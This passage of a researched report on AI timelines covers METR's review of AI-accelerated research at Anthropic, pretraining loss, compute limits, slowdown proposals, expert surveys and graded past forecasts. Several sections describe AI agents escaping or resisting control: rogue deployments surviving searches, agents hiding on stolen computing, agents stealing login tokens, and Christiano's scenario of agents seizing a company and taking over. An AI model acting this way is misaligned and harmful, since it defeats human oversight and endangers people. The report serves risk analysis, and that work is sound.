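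All the AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and its August forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible. A forecast of what will actually happen should therefore give somewhat later dates.

### Whether AI really caused the speed-up

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI causes most of the current speed-up. METR says much of the hidden evidence also has several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the question.

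In August, Anthropic played down how much AI was speeding up its research, even though a company about to sell shares might want to look as if it is progressing quickly. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company's public risk report described research as significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for accelerated research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based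 on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

Another explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that this earlier break came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's did not speed up then. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, and the two speed-ups came about a year apart. Agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up, so Anthropic's may also have come from reasoning training.

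This would explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers. It is also partly consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. The disagreement is over what has kept progress fast since then, and METR's evidence on that question is mostly redacted. A one-off change in training should produce a steeper but straight line, while strong feedback should make the line curve upwards. But if ideas are getting harder to find, AI might have to contribute more and more just to keep the line straight, so another year of steady progress wouldn't rule out feedback.

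The size of Anthropic's models may matter too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found quite a good fit with a sudden jump at the larger Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. If AI caused 80% of that increase in pace, it would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.7, which would still be more than Greenblatt expected.

A harder problem is that AECI mostly measures work with clear answers. Choosing a promising research direction has no clear answer, and METR's tests of judgment suggest that models are much weaker at it. If agents make coding and testing almost instant but people still have to choose what to test, those choices will take most of the remaining time. Research could then go several times faster than before and still be far from running without people.

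### What pretraining loss adds

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), released on 22 November, offers a different kind of evidence, OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss. Companies build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of a huge body of text, and reinforcement learning then improves its performance on tasks. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers progress in prediction the key to understanding how AI advances.

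Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code.

The recent drop in loss may reflect a backlog of earlier work, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's research is going seven times faster. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026 and used the ideas and processors that had piled up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Since 2022, the loss has fallen by an average of roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the slope before the break. If gw is right, that average is a better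 guide to the underlying pace, and the loss should soon start falling more slowly.

The measurements also have problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says that OpenAI tested the models on little text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens (the pieces they predict), which may affect the comparison.

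GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and can do far more. Nearly all of that improvement came from training after pretraining. Loss may now be improving without a matching gain in capability, since OpenAI's loss has improved faster than its past trend while two broad indexes of capability have stayed on theirs. METR's tentative explanation, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output. The loss figures are therefore good evidence that OpenAI has resumed rapid progress in pretraining, but weak evidence about how soon its agents will become more capable.

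### Algorithms, processors and power

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with the company's own loss curve and an account of where its progress comes from. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the best available, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing it used.

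This makes a strong feedback loop more plausible, because human or AI researchers can improve algorithms without waiting for a larger data centre. It also reduces the research labour needed in Cotra's calculation. If algorithms account for 80% of progress, they only need to improve 2.25 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, which takes about five times the labour instead of nine.

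But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. If a fifth of the time between one advance and the next goes to experiments that can't be sped up, even infinitely fast researchers could make progress only five times faster. Better researchers could raise that limit somewhat by running fewer useless experiments. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, in which case even a brilliant AI researcher couldn't discover their value with little computing power.

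The speed-up so far is evidence against the strictest version of this limit. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, so research can accelerate at least somewhat without a matching increase in processors. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Davidson still finds it very plausible that computing will limit progress to several times today's pace. The present speed-up is too small to test that.

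Electricity limits progress over a longer period. More processors need new buildings, power lines and power stations, and an AI that designs better algorithms can't do much to speed up their construction. A power shortage probably won't slow progress much in 2027, since companies can keep improving algorithms on the processors they have. It would matter more by 2030 if the easier improvements had run out.

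### What it would do to the dates for dangerous agents

METR's latest doubling time for agents' time horizons, 3.6 months, already reflects today's accelerated research, so applying a 1.7-fold speed-up to it would count the same acceleration twice. The dates would come forward only if research accelerated further.

Suppose a superhuman AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027 and halves the doubling time. The date for month-long tasks at 50% reliability wouldn't change, because agents would already have reached them in mid-2027. Later targets would come much sooner. With Naam's 33-fold discount for real work, agents would reach year-long tasks at 80% reliability in late spring 2029 instead of autumn 2030. If the doubling time before 2028 is seven months rather than 3.6, they would reach them in spring 2031 instead of mid-2034. So this speedup could bring that level of ability within five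 years even if progress first slowed to its long-run pace.

This matters most for sustained independent operation, which may require reliability over months. A superhuman AI researcher could also look for ways to train judgment, the skill that now lags, but it would have the same trouble as human researchers in telling whether it had succeeded. AI-run research would do much less for material self-sufficiency, because it does little to shorten the months it takes to find out when a robot's joints wear out.

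### What a deliberate slowdown would change

OpenAI and Anthropic have both discussed limiting the pace. Pachocki proposes "common limits", under which companies would not train models past a certain loss until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities to appear as log-perplexity enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.7. A company's models would pass through a window that wide in about seven weeks at the pace since February, compared with eleven months at the earlier pace.

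A company could easily get around a limit on loss alone by using reinforcement learning to keep making its agents more capable. OpenAI made most of its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 with hardly any change in loss. Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token and makes them look closer to any limit than OpenAI's.

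Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose instead to limit how companies use their processors. In their example, the share used for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% is used to serve customers. Under Cotra's simple model, a cut of that size, to about 30% of the former computing for experiments, would slow algorithmic progress to 55% of its former pace. If AI does most of the research, the cut would also reduce the computing available to run the AI researchers, and progress could fall to about 30% of its former pace. Twelve months of research would then take between 22 and 40 months. If the change took effect in January 2027, a superhuman AI researcher otherwise due at the end of that year would arrive between autumn 2028 and spring 2030.

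Such a rule would work only if somebody could check that companies followed it. Dean and Larsen think basic records of processor use would be too easy to falsify, but further measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing. Laws that only require such figures wouldn't delay anything, but regulators would need the figures to enforce a limit.

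A complete pause would have a larger effect. It would have to last about four years to delay an automated researcher expected at the end of 2027 until December 2031, and longer if chip makers kept producing processors that companies could use as soon as it ended. It would also have to cover every country with a leading developer. Even then, existing agents would keep their current abilities, and criminals could keep building better software around the open-weight models they had downloaded.

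## What experts and forecasters expect

Trends and models can only extend existing measurements, and nobody has measured how long an agent could survive while people hunt for it. Experts can use judgment to account for such gaps, but their estimates are harder to check, and the best-known ones concern events other than the arrival of a dangerous agent.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm AI might do over five years. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

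The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those in their own areas. For each risk, they assigned probabilities, totaling 100%, to five levels of harm through September 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts answered once assuming nobody takes new precautions against AI risks, and again assuming governments and organizations take practical, cost-effective ones.

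| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (95% interval 16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | About 17% | 9% |

The 17% is approximate because the study gives only the drop of 8 points and the result.

"Dangerous capabilities" include hacking, deception, persuasion, weapons development and self-proliferation, which is close to autonomous replication. This category includes harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents. The second category covers people who use AI as a weapon, and the third comes closest to rogue agents. The three overlap, so adding their percentages would count some catastrophes twice.

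### Why 21.5% is not the chance that dangerous agents arrive

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported the first figure as a 20% chance that AI would either gain "dangerous weapons capabilities" or do harm on a massive scale. But the experts gave no probability that AI would gain any capability. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe, which also requires that somebody or something use the capability to terrible effect:

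P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(catastrophe, given the capability).

One expert might think dangerously capable AI is 95% likely to exist by 2030 and, if it does, 23% likely to cause a catastrophe. Another might put those probabilities at 30% and 72%. Both would estimate the overall chance of catastrophe at about 22%, although only the first expects dangerous AI within five years.

A catastrophe in the study's sense also doesn't require an autonomous agent. The scale describes its top level of financial loss, $100 billion, as economic collapse, but that is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output. Sourbut estimates that break-ins already cost trillions of dollars a year, so AI that made criminals slightly more productive could add $100 billion in damage even if people chose every target.

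The 21.5% average may also be far from what most of the experts answered. The interval of 16.9 to 26.4 shows how precisely the study measured the average, not how much the experts differed. About 120 of them claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, and an interval that wide from 120 answers implies a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 27 points. Since nobody can answer less than zero, most experts probably gave less than 21.5% and a minority gave far more. For example, the published numbers would fit a panel in which four fifths answered 8% and one fifth answered 75%.

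The choice of experts probably pushed the average up. They were specialists in AI risk, and some had put themselves forward. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer three rounds of questions about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than people with good forecasting records.

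Because the answers are old, they may instead place the danger too far in the future. One of the more worried experts thought that by 2030 models might be able to do engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours, and so mount sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. By METR's measurements, models reached 40 hours about a year after that forecast.

### The survey of AI authors

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated this as the most recent large survey of experts.

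The 69-year gap between the two dates makes little sense, because machines that are better at every task could also do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to the time needed to put AI to work across the economy, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. A more likely explanation is that respondents pictured different things when they read the two questions. They might have thought of a series of tests for "every task" and of surgeons, plumbers and judges for "every occupation".

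Even with the same definition, how the question is asked can change the answer by 10 to 15 years. For instance, asking when the chance will reach 50% can give a different date from asking what the chance is by a given year. Answers also changed between surveys. A year earlier, the median dates were 13 years later for machines that are better than people at every task and 48 years later for full automation.

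For a five-year claim, the probabilities for early dates matter more than the medians. The same researchers gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027. Linear interpolation between that and 50% in 2047 gives 18% by the end of 2031. So even in 2023, a typical AI researcher didn't rule out that within eight years machines would be far more capable than a dangerous agent needs to be.

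The survey is now mainly of historical interest because its respondents answered before agents could do much useful work, and before AI had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad or solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Both questions also cover physical work. An agent that can hide on rented servers could exist many years before a robot that can replace a plumber, so 2047 was not a forecast of when dangerous agents would arrive.

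### Prediction platforms and panels

Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, sets fixed conditions for when the event in each question counts as having happened. One of its best-known questions about general AI has no robotics requirement, while a stricter one requires, among other things, a system that can assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates on such questions had moved from 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even where the conditions include robotics.

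The Metaculus forecasts are therefore much earlier than the survey's, but neither Metaculus question requires a system that can act without instructions, pay for its own computing or resist a shutdown. Agents might become dangerous online long before any system meets the stricter question's model car requirement. A system that runs only on its developer's computers might be enough to satisfy the easier question.

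Saeri and colleagues cite another Metaculus question, on whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, and say their own results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". By that standard, a figure of 21.5% would agree with a platform estimate of just over 2%, so the agreement may be weak.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks about events that kill more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people. In earlier forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths, estimates of the probability of such an event by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. These estimates are at least 60 times lower than the Delphi figure, but the death threshold is 800 times higher and financial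 losses don't count, so it is unclear how much the two groups disagree.

The Institute initially misdescribed the panel's first results, from 2025. It announced that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The question had asked what share of the panel would pick that scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to pick the rapid scenario, would also have answered 23%. The Institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out.

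A question with a short deadline and a published answer avoids most of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes one that the panel now has, about METR's time horizon. That question requires no robots and is more relevant to autonomous agents than any question about general intelligence.

### Christiano's one-year warning

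Paul Christiano's September warning about losing control of AI gave no date or probability, but in November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of AI taking over within the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He thinks the risk is significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. He also thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, will arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

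If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, these figures imply a more than 30% chance that superintelligence would lead to one. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises how Christiano thinks a takeover could happen. A group of agents inside an AI company, like the group that attacked Hugging Face but far more capable, gains control of the company and copies itself to computers outside it. Billions of copies take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the US government. The scenario starts with a rogue deployment and continues with sustained independent operation, but the agents wouldn't need to be materially self-sufficient, since people could keep running the power stations.

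Christiano cites rapid AI progress and weak security at AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from AI in about a month, and to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled. He also said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and could have taken most of the companies' work on algorithms. If a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and carry on. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take 6 to 12 months.

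His warning is hard to dismiss because he helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view that companies should pause now.

Christiano's figure is also much higher than the Delphi panel's 21.5%, which comes to less than 5% a year if spread evenly over five years. The panel's figure also covers many events far less serious than the overthrow of a government. Yet Christiano thinks a takeover in the next year probably won't happen. Headlines that put it "12 months away" give the earliest plausible date. His warning in a Toronto lecture a week earlier that the risk will be high within three years is more relevant to a five-year claim.

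### Patel and the example of mathematics

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

The main reason is AI's progress in mathematics, from barely solving high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in autumn 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that it solved the prize problem without being able to do either. He thinks this kind of problem-solving will matter even more in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mostly want to know whether it works.

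The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that somebody could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before researchers published it in 2017, because its main ingredient was already well known. Persistent agents with a wide knowledge of the literature might find many combinations of known ideas that people have overlooked.

The comparison with mathematics fails when an idea is expensive to test. A computer can check a finished proof with little computing power, but a company may have to train a very large model to learn whether a new design works. Patel also says that usage among OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 over the summer. That increase reflects how much researchers rely on agents and doesn't measure what they discover with them.

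In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel agrees with sceptics that today's models lack basic learning abilities, and he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. His forecast therefore depends on AI researchers, human or artificial, developing abilities that current agents lack. An agent in hiding would also need to learn from experience, because training can't teach it in advance how a particular company's security team behaves.

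### The sceptics

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the view that it is something like a separate species. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

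When Anthropic announced in September that Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research, Narayanan denied that this meant an intelligence explosion was close. He argues that handing a task to AI isn't the same as automating it, and that automating every task wouldn't automate the whole process or necessarily speed up progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need people and release new versions only moderately faster. It is unclear whether users are better off.

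He expects the same in research. People can give an AI any task they understand well enough to specify, but they will keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to put into words. He also warns that science as a whole could slow down even as individual researchers produce more, partly because people who use similar models end up with similar ideas. His team has found that agents lack creativity and judgment, but he leaves this out of his argument because better models might soon overcome these weaknesses. This makes his argument more durable than scepticism based on the latest model's limitations.

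METR's November assessment is evidence against part of it, because greater output at Anthropic seems to have come with faster progress, at least on tasks with clear answers. But people still make the decisions between those tasks, and a doubling is much less than an intelligence explosion would involve.

Narayanan's argument is much less reassuring about dangerous agents than about superintelligence. A research organisation needs people to choose goals, settle disagreements and decide what counts as a good result. Theft requires much less of this human judgment, and in one case Anthropic investigated, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 companies. Narayanan wants to protect the human role, and thinks a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people would be a better target for regulation than superintelligence.

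Naam is also sceptical of runaway self-improvement. According to the introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he foresaw the rise of solar power and batteries long before most people did, so it is hard to accuse him of underestimating exponential trends.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from people forecasting different events. Mowshowitz lists six that people may mean when they discuss AI timelines: a new capability, an effect on the physical world, a point after which human decisions no longer matter, AI running AI research by itself, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. These could be years apart, and the point of no return might pass before anybody notices a takeover. Someone who expects humans to lose control in 2029 and someone who expects a visible takeover in 2032 may therefore be describing the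 same future.

Estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, are even vaguer. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives figures from 10% to 99.99% and notes that doom can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. Most of these figures also have no time limit, so even a very high one is compatible with no catastrophe for fifty years. Hinton, who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, calls such numbers wild guesses.

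Forecasters disagree even when they are predicting the same event. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Ege Erdil both estimate the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and Erdil at about 20%.

| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
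|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takes over by November 2027 | About 10% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence by November 2027, if nobody slows down | About 33% |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Expects it |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

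A single date can be misleading. Erdil's median of 2040 would, on its own, place him among the sceptics, but he also gives a one-in-five chance of an upheaval within about two years. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their odds isn't huge, and that either figure is high enough to require a serious plan.

The forecasters who expect superintelligence soon are also less independent than they look. Patel, Christiano and the AI Futures Project all announced earlier dates in November, and all cited METR's report on Anthropic. If that report overstates how much AI is speeding up research, all three forecasts are wrong for the same reason. Mowshowitz thinks they were right to move their dates earlier, but that much of the evidence had been available for months. This suggests that the sudden shift came partly from people catching up on older evidence and partly from new information.

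The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that are often made together: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world almost at once. Each claim predicts a direction of change and a speed, and a person can accept the direction while doubting the speed. Narayanan and Patel disagree mainly about whether the first claim leads to the second, which is an empirical question. If AI takes over nearly all the specified tasks in research and progress stays at about twice its old pace, Narayanan will have been right about the human bottleneck.

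An agent could operate independently for a long time even if none of the three claims is true. It could keep itself running on stolen computing while remaining worse than the best human experts at most things, as many human criminals are. Erdil predicts that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam. That would be a useful sign even for people who don't care about superintelligence, because winning an unfamiliar game requires exploring, remembering and recovering from mistakes, and an agent in hiding would need the same skills.

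## How earlier forecasts turned out

Many of the people who made forecasts for 2031 also made forecasts for 2025 and 2026, which can already be checked. Most of them expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Older forecasts for self-driving cars were mostly too optimistic, with companies promising services years before they could deliver them.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

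Some of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
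| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in maths | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

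Todd's two forecasts in the table were wrong by a wide margin, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. He did better on the time horizon, which he predicted would reach six hours by the end of 2026. If the other panellists also answered in August 2025, they expected the horizon to take 16 months to reach three hours, and it took eight.

Todd scored many of these forecasts before they fell due, which biases the results towards finding underestimates. A forecast for December 2026 can be proved too low as soon as a model beats it, but it can't be proved too high until the year ends. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue, for example, may still prove too high. But early scoring can't explain a gap between 32% and 94%.

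The misses in the table also share a cause, so they aren't all separate mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last. Todd's guesses were often halfway between the slow trend and the fast one, and the fast one continued. If the fast trend had stopped, many of the same people might have looked too optimistic on every question.

The last row shows a different kind of error. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 placed the event about 30 years away, and it happened in less than two. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Similar surveys also produced the 2047 estimate for machines that outperform people at everything, so that estimate now deserves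 little weight.

### Forecasters who got the benchmarks right

People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and its posts on X, who forecast AI scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were slightly too low for machine learning problems and too high for SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, where they predicted 88% and the result was 81%.

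The forecasters most underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions and the benchmark closest to dangerous autonomy. They expected the best score to rise from 35% to 62%, but it reached 82%. In terms of odds, that is an 8.5-fold rise instead of the threefold rise they expected. Some had reasoned that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking.

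The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk rating it gave its own models for "model autonomy", a category that included avoiding shutdown, from low to medium during 2025. The median answer was a 65% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating. One outcome is weak evidence of whether 65% was the right number, and OpenAI itself decided the result.

Half of the 421 forecasters expected machines to do every task better and at lower cost than people by 2030. Those who expected this later predicted the benchmarks slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. A good record of predicting next year's scores therefore doesn't help us judge whose forecasts for 2031 to believe. Expertise may not help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament on existential risks, in which superforecasters and specialists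 were almost equally accurate on short-run questions and neither group beat simple algorithms.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, when the best measured model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she chose a higher median because growth might have sped up. By March, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she judged that her forecast was already much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

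METR's latest figure, about 40 hours according to Faisal, matches Cotra's original 80th percentile, so she had given a result at least that high about a one-in-five chance. Her median was 0.74 doublings too low, or less than three months of progress at the latest pace.

Her revised guess looks worse. METR published its 40-hour figure six weeks before the end of the year, and going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the latest pace. The comparison is a little unfair to her, because METR has changed its tasks, newer models have come out since, and she doubted that anyone could measure such long horizons. Still, she seems to have overcorrected because of one very uncertain measurement. If the 12 hours and the 40 hours were both exact, the horizon would have doubled only about every five months between February and November.

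Cotra also suspects that the horizon will stop meaning much once it reaches several weeks. She argues that most year-long software projects are bundles of shorter tasks, so agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size by dividing up the work. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. A forecaster who predicts the horizon correctly could therefore still be years off about what agents with that horizon can do.

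### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, is easier to grade than most forecasts because it contains so many numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. They gave each prediction a pace, where 1 means the real world moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. They combined the averages for each category, such as computing power, into an overall pace of about 65% of the scenario's. By July 2026, a preliminary update had raised this to about 75%.

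The method affects the grade, because a plain average of the individual predictions already gave 75% in February, and their median was 84%. According to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and the two authors didn't want those seven to dominate the grade. The choice is reasonable, but they were grading their own work.

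Results for single predictions depend just as much on how they are measured. The AI 2027 scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo counted a best score of 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* credited the same model with 80% and a later one with 82% in September, and called the prediction remarkably close. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the scenario's pace when compared with the trajectory implied by the scenario's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times when compared with the published graph, which contained an error. AI's contribution to research was behind the forecast mainly because the AI Futures Project had overestimated its starting level.

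In the scenario, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence takes up all of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected progress to be slower than in either case, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow down.

Since the February grade, events have mostly run ahead of *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz reckons that METR's finding that the pace of research at Anthropic has doubled is several months ahead of the scenario. According to Todd, the largest AI company was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with $38 billion in *AI 2027*. The *AI 2027* team moved its own dates later during 2025 and then earlier throughout 2026. By autumn, using the February grade as a fixed discount would have made the scenario's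 forecasts less accurate, at least for research and revenue.

### Amodei's "pretty close" and Bengio's five years

In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one of the few dated forecasts about AI agents surviving on their own. He was describing Anthropic's AI safety levels, a risk scale modelled on the biosafety levels used for viruses, to Ezra Klein of the New York Times. At level 4, he said, tests would show that models were "pretty close" to being able to "replicate and survive in the wild". According to the transcript in Metacast's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, he added that level 4 "could happen anywhere from 2025 to 2028", and that he could be wrong.

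Press coverage made the forecast sound more certain than it was. A Futurism story, available in summary as This Week Health's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able*, dropped "pretty close" from the headline and kept only the earliest year. That version was wrong, because no model could survive unaided in 2025. There is no public evidence that one can now.

Amodei's actual forecast has held up better. The best models can now usually copy another model's weights onto weakly defended machines, but METR found early this year that a rogue deployment would probably not withstand a serious search. Whether that counts as "pretty close" is a matter of judgment, and two years of the window remain. Anthropic hadn't finished defining level 4 when he spoke and has since dropped replication from the relevant thresholds, so it will probably never announce that his forecast came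 true. He also thought that level 3, which concerns help with biological weapons and hacking, could easily come in 2024 or 2025. Anthropic adopted its level 3 protections in May 2025.

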